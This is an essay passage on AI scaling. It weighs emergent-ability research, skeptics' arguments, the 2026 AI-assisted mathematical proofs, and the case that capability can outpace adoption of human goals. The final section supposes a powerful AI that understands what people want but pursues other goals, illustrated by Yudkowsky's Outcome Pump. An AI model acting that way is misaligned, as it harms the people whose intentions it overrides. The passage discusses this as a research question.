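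Steinhardt's third anchor is a thought experiment about a perfect optimizer, an AI system that always finds the action that best achieves its objective. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version, a system told to make paperclips turns the whole planet into paperclip factories. Thought experiments like this can reveal problems that no present system has. But they leave out most of what researchers know about neural networks, including that these networks often generalize in natural ways, and Steinhardt thinks that people who rely on them tend to be too pessimistic. Early thought experiments also involved a single AI system far ahead of all other technology, whereas he expects many systems with a continuous range of abilities.

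In a thought experiment that doesn't assume a perfect optimizer, Steinhardt imagines an AI assistant that works for a long time and learns mostly on the job rather than in training. Training would then control its behavior less, and any drives it happened to have would matter more. Since learning on the job is much faster than training, this change could come suddenly.

In a later essay, *Anchor Weights for ML*, Steinhardt gave current systems a weight of 4, complex systems such as brains and economies 3, thought experiments 2, and humans 0.3. If current systems suggested a 10% chance of some new ability, complex systems 40% and thought experiments 70%, his weights for these three would give an average of 33%, and equal weights would give 40%. The result depends more on those percentages than on the weights, and the method has no rule for choosing the percentages.

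One reader objected that all of Steinhardt's evidence for qualitative change came from experiments and asked whether philosophical reasoning had ever predicted better. Steinhardt replied that he didn't consider philosophical reasoning superior. He described his own mix as 70% empirical and 30% philosophical, and he took the field's default to be 95% and 5%.

### Abilities that smaller models lack

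Researchers soon applied the argument to language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller models don't. The paper adds that nobody could have predicted such an ability just by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" (2022) describes a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute. Scores then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations, in the version with 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models showed the same pattern but needed about 10²³ operations.

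Another test, Word in Context, asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than guessing, even at their largest sizes, which were trained with up to about 5 × 10²³ operations. The OpenAI researchers who built GPT-3 suspected its design or training objective and suggested trying a different kind of model. But Google's PaLM beat guessing without such a change in design, using about five times as much compute (2.5 × 10²⁴ operations). This is probably the best single example for people who expect new abilities from scale, because experts had seen the earlier models fail and drawn the wrong conclusion.

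According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), Wei and colleagues listed 137 emergent abilities. But some of the jumps in ability may be less sharp than they look. On the Word in Context benchmark, for example, the score jumps between two PaLM models that differ about eightfold in compute. There is no model between them, so the score could have climbed steadily across that gap.

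The threshold also depends on how developers train the model. Wei and colleagues found 14 tasks on which LaMDA with 137 billion parameters and GPT-3 with 175 billion did about as well as guessing, while a PaLM model with 62 billion did better, which they suspect was due to better training data and differences in design. Training models to follow written instructions at first seemed to work only at 68 billion parameters or more, but another group soon got similar behavior from a model with 11 billion. Better methods might therefore produce a new ability without any increase in compute.

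### How a scoring rule can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and an answer counts only if all n tokens are right, then

accuracy ≈ pⁿ

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (Schaeffer et al., 2023) uses a simple model to show how smooth improvement can look like a sudden breakthrough. As models grow, their loss falls smoothly, so the probability of getting each token right, p = exp(−loss), rises smoothly. If an answer counts as correct only when all n of its tokens are right, accuracy is roughly pⁿ. When n is large, accuracy can stay near zero until p is close to 1 and then rise steeply.

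Suppose a task has ten steps, all of which must be right, and each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.1 to the chance of getting a step right.

| Compute | Chance of getting a step right | Average steps right | All ten right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.6 | 6 | 0.6% |
| 100 | 0.7 | 7 | 2.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.8 | 8 | 10.7% |
| 10,000 | 0.9 | 9 | 34.9% |

Raising per-step accuracy from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the chance of completing all ten steps from about 0.1% to 35%. Increasing scale from 1 to 100 adds less than 3 percentage points, while increasing it from 100 to 10,000 adds 32, although each increase adds two correct steps on average. Small tests make the jump look even sharper. On a test with 100 such tasks, the smallest model has a 91% chance of solving none, so it would probably seem to lack the ability.

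The formula assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is false, but it predicted the results of their experiments fairly well. They gave two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems to four models from the GPT-3 family. When only exact answers counted, the larger models seemed to gain the ability suddenly. When the researchers scored the same outputs by how many edits would correct them, performance improved smoothly. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model got a few exactly right. The figures in Wei and colleagues' list fit this account, since GPT-3 needed about 13 times as much compute for four- and five-digit sums as for three-digit ones.

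The pattern extends beyond arithmetic. Schaeffer and colleagues examined claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, and found that more than 92% of the claimed cases used one of two scoring rules. One requires the output to match the target exactly, and the other gives credit on a multiple-choice question only if the model gives the correct option the highest probability. They also made image-processing networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a scoring rule that produced this effect.

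In Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, Schaeffer said there was no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". That claim goes further than the experiments, which show that some jumps in ability are gradual when scored differently, and that someone with the right measurements could have predicted them. They don't show that a large model adds numbers by the same method as a small one, because an ability can improve smoothly while the mechanism behind it changes.

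### Jumps that survive a smoother score

Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists didn't think this work fully dispelled the idea of emergence. One reply is that the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a cyberattack that completes nine of its ten steps fails. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about practical and policy decisions in general. The reply is a good defense of the claim that useful abilities can arrive suddenly, but sudden abilities can still be predictable. Someone who had measured the individual steps could have estimated when whole answers would start to be right.

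Changing the score also can't explain every result in Wei and colleagues' paper. Further training on written instructions made LaMDA-type models worse if they had been trained with about 7 × 10²¹ operations or fewer, and better if they had been trained with 10²³. Any new score that keeps the results in the same order would still show harm in the smaller models and benefit in the larger ones, so the larger models did respond differently. The change could still have been gradual, with the harm shrinking until it became a benefit.

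Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested the objection more directly. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of text and tested them on 12 tasks during training. On eight tasks, scores rose from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (two collections of exam questions and two of maths word problems), models of all three sizes scored no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. On the exam questions, the probability that the models gave to the correct answer showed the same threshold, although it is a continuous measure.

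Du and colleagues also explain how a smooth score can mislead. Schaeffer and colleagues had used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. On a question with four options, a model that puts 100% on an option picked at random averages 1.5, while one that gives each option 25% scores 0.75. The score can therefore halve when a model only becomes less confident, and this would look like steady progress toward answering correctly.

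These results are better evidence for a threshold than for a leap. Models made no visible progress on the four tasks until their loss fell below 2.2, and then they improved gradually. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models on less text, and all of them did about as well as guessing on those tasks, so a forecaster with only their scores would have had no trend to extrapolate. Snell and colleagues found emergence on two benchmarks even when they scored models by the probability assigned to the right answer. Such cases aren't the rule, though. Lourie and colleagues list sudden breakthroughs as only one of five patterns among the tasks whose scores didn't follow a simple trend.

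### Differences between training runs

Most of these studies have only one training run at each size, so they can't separate the effect of size from luck. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small networks hundreds of times from different random seeds, which set the starting parameters and the order of the data. The networks learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits, and the researchers tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, with some networks adding the longer numbers well and others failing badly.

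As the networks grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the share of networks that succeeded mostly rose gradually. Suppose the chance of success at five successive sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. A group that trains one network at each size has a 27% chance of seeing its first success at the second size, a 32% chance at the third and a 22% chance at the fourth. Different groups would therefore report different thresholds, even though the chance of success rises by the same amount at each step.

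The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact accuracy with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst digit of each answer, so they were not an artifact of scoring. One change was abrupt, however. Single-layer networks never learned to add the longer numbers, however wide they were, but a cluster of successful networks appeared suddenly once there were three layers. This suggests that networks below a minimum size cannot learn the skill. Most networks succeeded only at sizes well above this minimum, so the size at which one run succeeds can be a poor guide to the minimum.

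The researchers also tried this with real language models. They partly reset Qwen2.5 models with 80 different seeds and trained them further on news text mixed with exam questions. When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the models with half a billion parameters scored near zero. At 10% they split into two clusters, and above 20% they all did about as well as guessing or better. Models with 1.5 billion parameters all reached that level at 10%. But the split mainly reflected whether a model had learned to answer in the required format, which is a much smaller step than learning to reason. Nobody has trained enough copies of a frontier model to see whether its important abilities cluster in the same way.

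### Forecasting an ability before it appears

In the hardest case for a forecaster, every existing model does no better than guessing. Snell and colleagues got around this by fine-tuning weak models, which means training them further on examples of the task. Fine-tuned models begin to succeed at a higher loss than models that get only a few examples in their prompt, and more fine-tuning data raises that loss further. They fitted the relationship with

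E = k (log D)^a + c

where E is the loss at which the ability first appears, D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and k, a and c are constants. Reducing D to the few examples that fit in a prompt gives a forecast for models without fine-tuning. On four benchmarks the forecast loss was within 0.1 of the true one, and in some cases the method worked with a quarter of the compute needed for the ability to appear. A fourfold reach is useful to a developer planning the next model, but it's far short of a hundredfold.

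van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, reached much further by making the test easier instead of training the models on it. In the version that worked best on their main series of models, a stronger model with the worked solution in its prompt influences each token of the answer. The hint level H sets how strong that influence is, and H = 0 is the ordinary test. With enough help even a weak model gets some answers right, so the researchers could fit one curve to compute and hints together:

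accuracy = max( F, B + (A − B) σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃) )

C is the logarithm of training compute, and F is the score of models that can't yet do the task. A and B are the upper and lower limits of the S-curve σ, and the β values are fitted constants. More compute and more help both move a model along the same curve. Setting H to zero gives a forecast for the ordinary test.

The researchers used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and a family of models called Delphi. Without hints, every model trained with fewer than 10²² operations scored 2% or less. The method used models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations to forecast the 25.9% score of a model trained with a thousand times as many, 10²³, and was accurate to within 3 percentage points. A standard curve fitted to the same smaller models was off by 13 points. The ability was emergent by Wei and colleagues' definition, since the smaller models'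 ordinary scores showed no sign of it.

This is strong evidence against the claim that emergent abilities can't be predicted. Across all reported model families and benchmarks, the median error was 4.3 points, compared with 21 for the standard method. But the tests used models that already existed, and only the Delphi family was built for this kind of study. The method also needs benchmarks with worked solutions. Chance variation between training runs affected accuracy too. Over nine forecasts, the average error was 3.3 points when the researchers averaged several seeds at most sizes, and 10.2 points when they used only the original runs, mostly one per size.

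Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, studied when during training language models learn induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence by finding where it occurred before. Howe trained 30 small models that differed only in their random seeds, and they learned induction after 5,650 to 7,400 steps. A simpler component, which looks back at the previous token, formed earlier in every run. The models formed this component in almost the same order as they learned induction, with a rank correlation of 0.977. Its formation gave a median warning of 975 steps, about 15% of the run. A rule based on the training loss ranked the models equally well but gave only 50 steps' warning, by which time the change had begun.

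Howe then held the rule fixed and tested it on new models. The forecast interval contained the true time in 10 of 10 runs with a wider network and in 9 of 10 with a different artificial language. The rule gave no false alarms on models that Howe had prevented from learning induction. But in a language where looking at the previous token was useful even without induction, it gave a false alarm on all ten models that couldn't learn induction. Adding an early sign of copying behavior to the rule removed these false alarms. The warning sign worked only when Howe understood what it was for, and nobody has that understanding for most abilities of large models.

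All three methods also require someone to name the ability first. Steinhardt's argument still holds for abilities nobody has thought of, because forecasters have no test results to extrapolate from.

### What would count as a new kind of ability

A benchmark score can't show whether an ability is new in kind. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) uses a stricter standard from the study of complex systems. A system shows emergence when it reorganizes so that a new and often simpler description predicts its behavior without the microscopic details. For example, we can predict how a gas behaves from its temperature and pressure, without tracking its molecules. To show emergence in a language model, researchers would have to find such a description of its internal workings, as well as a rise in its score.

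They also distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence. A calculator contains many efficient procedures for arithmetic, but a gifted mathematician is not just a huge collection of calculators. In their view, language models have shown emergent capability at best, and emergent intelligence remains unproven. A model with a hundred times the compute could pass many more tests and still not meet their standard for intelligence.

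The claim that scale brings new kinds of ability is well supported for small networks, if a new kind of ability means one that relies on a new mechanism. Howe's models developed a component that made induction possible, and models with one layer could not learn it at all. For large models, the evidence is mostly scores, which could reflect either a new mechanism or a better version of an old one. Abilities do appear suddenly in single runs and on all-or-nothing scores, but much of the suddenness disappears when researchers average over runs or give partial credit. Emergence was unpredictable in the scores that Wei and colleagues plotted, but it is not unpredictable as a general rule.

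A decisive experiment would need many runs at closely spaced sizes. Researchers could train models at eight sizes, using ten random seeds for each, with compute doubling at each step up to 10²³ operations for the largest. That covers a 128-fold increase in compute and would take about 2 × 10²⁴ operations in total, less than Google had used to train PaLM by 2022. Before training the larger models, they would register forecasts for tasks that all the small ones fail, including some they expect the larger models to fail too. They would score the results both with and without partial credit and look for new mechanisms inside the models that succeed.

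If the average over seeds still jumped between neighboring model sizes under a continuous score, neither scoring nor luck could explain the sudden change. If the registered forecasts failed on most tasks, the claim of unpredictability would regain much of its support. Outsiders who hadn't seen the forecasts could look for abilities nobody had named by writing new tasks after the largest models were finished and testing models of every size on them. The share of these tasks that no forecast had covered and only the large models could do would be a first measure of how often a hundredfold increase brings surprises.

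## The case that greater scale gives more of the same

Some skeptics accept the fitted curves and still doubt that a hundredfold increase would change much. They argue that what a system can do depends on how it works, and that making it bigger doesn't add a part it lacks. A telescope with a hundred times the light-collecting area shows much fainter stars, but it won't pick up sound. If language models lack something people rely on, such as a working model of the physical world, a hundred times the compute should improve their predictions of text without supplying what is missing.

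In June 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, an exchange with the psychologist Steven Pinker that covers most of the arguments discussed here. GPT-3 was then the usual example of a large model, and two of its critics, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, had been collecting its blunders.

### Intelligence as a set of mechanisms

Pinker began by separating the question of whether people think and speak the way GPT-3 does from the question of whether enlarging such models is a good way to build better AI. On the first, he pointed out that GPT-3 needed half a trillion words of training text, or about 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children get pretty good at language after three years. This difference is strong evidence that children learn differently. Pinker recognized that it has less bearing on the second question, because a machine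 can match or beat a natural system while working in another way, as airplanes do.

Pinker argued that "general intelligence" isn't a quantity. He defined intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. A basketball strategy that is smart for a team trying to win is stupid for one trying to lose, so there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. He expected "better and better gadgets", not an all-purpose superintelligence. He also doubted that larger versions of GPT would avoid its blunders, because enormous training sets could at best compensate for the models' lack of a world model.

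Pinker's definition isn't enough to establish his conclusion. One reader, Andrew Gauthier, replied that Pinker had confused a strategy with the system that produces it. A basketball strategy may suit only one of two sets of rules, but a good coach can devise a strategy for either.

The telescope comparison has a weakness too, because telescopes aren't trained. A larger neural network trained from scratch can develop mechanisms that the smaller one didn't have. Howe's induction component and the layers that Zhao and colleagues' networks needed for long addition are small examples. A skeptic therefore has to name a mechanism and explain why training a larger network won't produce it.

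### Einstein at a thousand times the speed

Aaronson said he had no definition of general intelligence, so he gave the example of a program that says whatever Albert Einstein would say but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would find special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later, because a year of Einstein's thinking would take it about nine hours. If the mind is a kind of computation, such a program could work by simulating Einstein's brain neuron by neuron. If there were also fast copies of other great scientists and artists, people would have little intellectual work left.

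The example shows that something most people would call superintelligence is possible in principle, but not that anyone is close to building it. Aaronson said this too, and allowed that someone could consistently believe that all of AI's progress so far had covered 0% of the distance.

Pinker replied that nobody was building an Einstein, and that Einstein himself was brilliant only at some things. In the early 1950s, for example, Einstein thought that only a world government could save mankind, and a faster Einstein would have reached the same view sooner. But a system that could do only Einstein's physics would still change the world, so the objection is more about whether to call such a system an Einstein than about how large its effects would be.

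His next objection was that the number of possible scientific theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so a search that runs a thousand times faster gets hardly any further. If stating a theory takes n yes-or-no choices, there are 2ⁿ candidates. Since 2¹⁰ is about 1,000, a thousandfold speed-up lets a blind search handle only ten more choices in the same time.

Aaronson called this a "switcheroo", because the program in his example was already as good as Einstein at finding shortcuts through the space of theories before he sped it up. The order matters because good judgment reduces the number of candidates to try. If it rules out some options at each step, so that on average b remain instead of 2, a search of n steps has bⁿ candidates instead of 2ⁿ.

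| Options left per choice (b) | Candidates at 100 choices | Extra choices from a 100-fold speed-up | Extra choices from a 1,000-fold speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (blind search) | 10³⁰ | 7 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 11 | 17 |
| 1.1 | 14,000 | 48 | 72 |

Pinker is right that the quality of a search matters far more than its speed, and Aaronson is right that speed helps a good searcher much more than a blind one. Running a hundred copies of a model, or running it a hundred times faster, does not change b. Training a larger model might reduce b, and no one in the exchange argues that it can't.

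Davis changed the thought experiment to a mediocre physicist of 1910, who rejected relativity and even atoms, sped up a thousandfold. Davis thought this physicist would probably produce thousands of mediocre papers. He granted that a fast Einstein would have produced relativity within a week or so, but doubted that much more would have followed. Aaronson had already called it radical to think that a thousand more years at Einstein's peak would add little. Nobody can check either intuition. For AI, though, the mediocre physicist is the more useful example, because copying a system or speeding it up preserves its limits along with its strengths.

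Pinker's last objection was that science depends on experiments, and particle accelerators and clinical trials run at a speed set by the world. If a share w of the time in some field goes on waiting for results, and thinking becomes s times faster, the whole field speeds up by

1 / ( w + (1 − w)/s )

With s = 1,000 and half the time spent waiting, science goes only twice as fast. If waiting takes up 10% of the time, the gain is about 10-fold, and at 1% it is about 91-fold. The gain depends heavily on w, the share of time spent waiting, which differs between fields and is sometimes smaller than it looks. Another reader, Mateus Araújo, argued that the physics behind special relativity was in place by 1862, so a fast enough thinker could have found it 43 years early. That date is generous, since Michelson and Morley's experiment on the speed of light came in 1887, but even after that the idea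 took another 18 years. Pinker's point applies most in medicine and not at all in mathematics, which has no experiments to wait for.

### Sutskever's hundredfold

In the discussion under the exchange, the computer scientist Boaz Barak argued that progress would be less abrupt if it came from scale than if it came from new ideas. Charts of ability against model size use a logarithmic scale, which means that a model ten times bigger is usually only somewhat better. Training cost at the time grew with the square of model size, so a model a hundred times bigger would cost 10,000 times as much to train.

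Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, reached a similar view. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (November 2025), that from about 2020 to 2025 companies scaled up one recipe, pre-training on large amounts of text, because it was a low-risk way to spend money. Of a hundredfold increase in scale, he said, "It would be different, for sure," but he did not think it would transform everything, and he expected a return to research, with bigger computers.

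One of Sutskever's reasons is that text is finite. Developers have moved much of their compute to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training adjusts it according to a score. In the simplest version, the model may take many thousands of steps before it gets a score, so each attempt uses a lot of compute and teaches it little. People seem to have a value function, a running sense of how well things are going. A chess player who loses a piece, for example, knows at once that something went wrong. Sutskever thought value functions would make training more efficient, but that a model could learn the same things without one, only more slowly.

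Sutskever considers poor generalization the more basic problem. He compares two students of competitive programming, one who practices for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, and another who practices for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and he thinks models resemble an extreme version of the first. This would explain why a model can do well on hard tests but, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second one and later bring back the first. He suspects that developers make the problem worse by designing training tasks to resemble the tests.

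Sutskever accepts that evolution prepared people to learn vision and movement quickly, but mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them. If people learn those efficiently and robustly, they probably have a better general method of learning than models do. This inference is reasonable, but it doesn't put a limit on what models can achieve. A slow learner with 10,000 hours of practice can still beat a quick one with 100, so the models' disadvantage matters most where there is little to practice on.

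Sutskever has a stake in this conclusion. His company, SSI, had raised $3 billion, less than its rivals were spending, and needs new ideas to matter more than the largest computers. To support the conclusion, he noted that the image-recognition network AlexNet ran on two graphics processors, and that no experiment in the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used more than 64. But Patel pointed out, and Sutskever agreed, that the transformer caught on only after researchers had validated it with more and more compute.

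Sutskever's remark also concerns only scale with the recipe held fixed. The 17-fold gain in time horizon estimated earlier for that case is consistent with "different, for sure", while the gain of more than 700-fold depends on better methods. Anyone who expects research to deliver those methods can accept both his remark and METR's trend. The remark also hasn't been tested yet, because training compute, at a growth rate of 5-fold a year, has grown only about 5-fold since he made it.

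### What LeCun and Marcus say is missing

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks language models are the wrong design for understanding the physical world, and explains why in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). A model can give a probability to every possible next word because the number of words is limited, but it can't do this for every possible next frame of a video. Even a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has about 10³⁰ possible versions, which differ mostly in details that can't be predicted.

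Scientists get around this by ignoring detail, as when they describe a gas without describing its individual molecules. LeCun wants AI systems to do the same, and his proposed design, called JEPA, has two parts that train together. An encoder turns the input into a summary that leaves out whatever can't be predicted, and a predictor works only with summaries. The main difficulty is stopping the encoder from producing the same summary for every input, which would make prediction trivially easy.

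LeCun also wants a world model, which predicts the next state from the present state and a possible action. A system with one could plan by searching for actions that lead to a goal, even in an unfamiliar situation. LeCun says that a pure language model does no such search and needs training for every kind of situation. Experts can write example answers for common questions, but there are endless uncommon ones, and a system that seemed brilliant can fail on a slightly different version of a question it handled well.

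The claim about "pure" language models is hard to test because LeCun says that systems that generate many candidate answers and choose the best are no longer pure. If every success is credited to an impure system, no result could disprove the claim. He also concedes that a computer can run a program or check a mathematical proof, so a system that produces either can grade itself without human experts. He has no doubt that machines will eventually match people in every field.

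Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has made the broadest case against relying on scale. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025), he repeats two arguments he first published in March 2022. The first is that scaling laws describe how well models predict words, which is different from comprehension. The second is that these laws are observations that may stop holding, as Moore's law for computer chips arguably did. As evidence he cites xAI's model Grok 3, which used 15 times the compute of Grok 2 but still reported an earthquake that had never happened and couldn't label the parts of a bicycle.

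A 15-fold increase is a little over half of a hundredfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so the case is relevant. But a few errors show only that the larger model still makes mistakes. Finding out whether greater scale reduces such errors would require giving both models the same questions and comparing their error rates.

Marcus made a more useful prediction in the same article about letting models reason longer before they answer. Developers had begun doing this and were showing off the results in mathematics and coding. He thought it worked in those fields because computers can generate huge amounts of verified data for them, and that it was unlikely to work as well in the open-ended real world.

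By September 2026 Marcus had a new kind of evidence to address. His *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) calls OpenAI's model a genuine advance. The model scored 63% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether models can work out the rules of unfamiliar environments, and 99% with a setup adapted to it. While solving the puzzles, it wrote itself compact symbolic notes about the state of the environment and the effect of each control. Marcus, who had campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, felt vindicated.

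Whether he was right to do so depends on where the note-taking came from. If OpenAI built it in, the episode supports the argument from missing parts. If it emerged from training a larger network, scale produced a mechanism that skeptics had said it wouldn't. Marcus complains that OpenAI has disclosed little about how the system works. But the 36-point gain from changing the setup shows that a model's score can depend heavily on something other than its size.

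### The mathematics of 2026

In his first reply to Pinker, Aaronson said the rest of the decade would settle several questions as developers "further scaled and tweaked" language models, including whether the models could generate original mathematical proofs. At least one skeptical reader thought that GPT's architecture, scaled up with reasonable amounts of data, couldn't solve novel mathematical problems, though he wasn't sure. He added that if he was wrong, the world would soon turn upside down.

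In September 2025, Aaronson (quoted in Willison 2025) wrote that AI could help an expert get unstuck but almost certainly couldn't write a whole research paper. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that ten months later, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse.

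In September 2026 an internal OpenAI model settled one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion. It proved that a solution can break down even when the force driving the fluid is smooth. Quanta Magazine explains that the prize problem requires the force to be smooth. A month later OpenAI released further results in 372 papers, according to *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). They include a faster method for the Fourier transform, a basic operation in signal processing.

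The Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859, followed in November. It implies that the number of primes up to n stays within roughly √n of a simple estimate. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) had reported that a research version of Claude tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, but raised the share of the zeros of Riemann's zeta function known to satisfy it from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week before.

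In October, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that AI had proved a weaker version of the Riemann Hypothesis, and that human experts had worked through the proof and understood it. On November 20, Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis, found with Claude, as 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists independent checks, including two separately written programs that accepted the whole proof.

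These results refute the claim that systems of this kind can't do original mathematics at the highest level. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, so a blind search would not reach a proof of the Riemann hypothesis however fast it ran. The systems must have had very good guidance about where to look, and a large part of it came from training. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even his most skeptical colleagues would have counted an AI solution to a Millennium problem as a warning sign, and he is impatient with people who now ask for a different one. In 2022 Pinker declined to rest his view on any single benchmark, which is defensible in science but means that no single result could count against it.

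These results don't show that scale alone would be enough, because none of them came from scale alone. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge first steered Claude through an easier version of the problem, then moved to one that might let them combine two ideas. He says Claude supplied a key step near the end. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) notes that Lean played a major role in the Navier–Stokes work. Hours before OpenAI's announcement, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster posted progress he had made with Alpöge, building on a program that two other mathematicians had started. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports rumors about where OpenAI's proof came from, and OpenAI denies all the allegations. Nobody outside the companies can say how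 much of the year's progress came from added compute.

Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, also points out that OpenAI didn't say how often its system failed, or whether Lean checked only finished proofs or helped to find them. He writes that the results could be a step toward general intelligence, or a clever use of Lean in a field where computers can check the answers.

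The failure rate matters because a checker can discard failed attempts automatically. Suppose a model proves a certain theorem in 1 of every 10,000 attempts. A hundred attempts give it about a 1% chance of at least one success, and a hundred times as many give it a 63% chance. Lean can identify any valid proof, so nobody has to read the failed ones. Without a checker, a user would have to guess which attempt to trust, and extra attempts would be almost useless. The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, which overstates the model's chances, since Nguyen and Fithian found that models usually succeed every time or fail every time on a given task. Still, it shows how a hundred times more of the same can produce something new when answers can be checked.

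Marcus was therefore right in 2025 about where progress would come, but he badly underestimated how much there would be. He wrote that AI companies were making "mild improvements" 21 months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Fields with checkable answers also cover more than his argument suggests, since they include much of programming. By November 2026 he was emphasizing money and reliability instead. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) grants that there is an argument that things are improving, but doubts that they will improve fast enough to justify the trillions being invested.

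The mathematical results can't test Pinker's point about experiments. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects that mathematicians will need years to understand the new proof for themselves, but Lean could certify it within a day. There is no similarly quick way to test a drug whose effects take five years to appear.

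## The case that ability can outrun understanding of human goals

Developers can train a model on millions of problems whose answers a program can check, as Lean checks proofs. No program can check whether an answer is what the person asking wanted, so the model's skill at checkable problems can grow a hundredfold without anyone finding out whether it serves people better. Some researchers conclude that a much more powerful system could be superb at achieving goals but bad at achieving the ones people intend.

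People who argue this way often conflate three claims: that a stronger system might misunderstand what people want, that it might understand but do something else, and that it might understand and behave well in situations like those in its training but go wrong elsewhere. It helps to separate goal understanding, the ability to work out what people want, including what they left unsaid, from goal adoption, which means acting on it. Evidence of understanding can be strong while evidence of adoption is weak, and much of the argument since GPT-4 has been repetitive because people switched between the two.

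### What a wish leaves out

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, imagined a device called the Outcome Pump, which uses a small time machine to reset time until a chosen outcome occurs. Your mother is inside a burning building, and you can't go in because you use a wheelchair. The pump doesn't understand English, so you identify her with a photo and set it to favor futures in which she is further from the center of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air.

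If you forbid explosions, she falls from a second-story window and breaks her neck. Each added rule still allows other bad outcomes, and ruling those out takes judgments about much more than her safety. Most people would let the family dog die to save her. It is less clear whether they would accept the death of a convicted murderer or the loss of every copy of a Bach fugue. Yudkowsky concluded that a wish is safe only if it includes the whole of human morality, which is finite, since it fits in a brain, but not small.

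The pump also shows how a flawed wish can look fine while the system carrying it out is weak. Yudkowsky gives each outcome its own chance of triggering a reset. If outcome i would normally happen with probability pᵢ and triggers a reset with probability rᵢ, the chance of ending up with it is

P(i) = pᵢ(1 − rᵢ) / Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − rⱼ)

Suppose that without the pump your mother has a 90% chance of staying inside, a 10% chance of being carried 50 meters away, and a one-in-a-million chance of being thrown 100 meters by an explosion. Let M be the pump's strength, so that each extra 50 meters multiplies (1 − r) by M.

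| M | Stays inside | Carried out | Thrown out by an explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 47% | 53% | 0.005% |
| 1,000 | 0.9% | 98% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.005% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 million | almost 0 | 1% | 99% |

The first hundredfold increase in M nearly doubles the chance of a rescue, the second halves it, and the third makes an explosion almost certain. Anyone who extended the trend from the first increase would have wrongly expected the second to help too. The wish is equally flawed at every value of M. The numbers are invented, and the reversal happens only because a disaster scores higher than the rescue and the pump can bring it about. Whether real systems could bring about disasters like that is an open question, but a good record at low power can't rule them out.

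The pump in the story has no mind, so it cannot misunderstand anyone. In 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the essay saying that his point was how much developers would have to build into a superintelligence's goals, and that he had never meant it would fail to predict human values.

### Training on what can be scored

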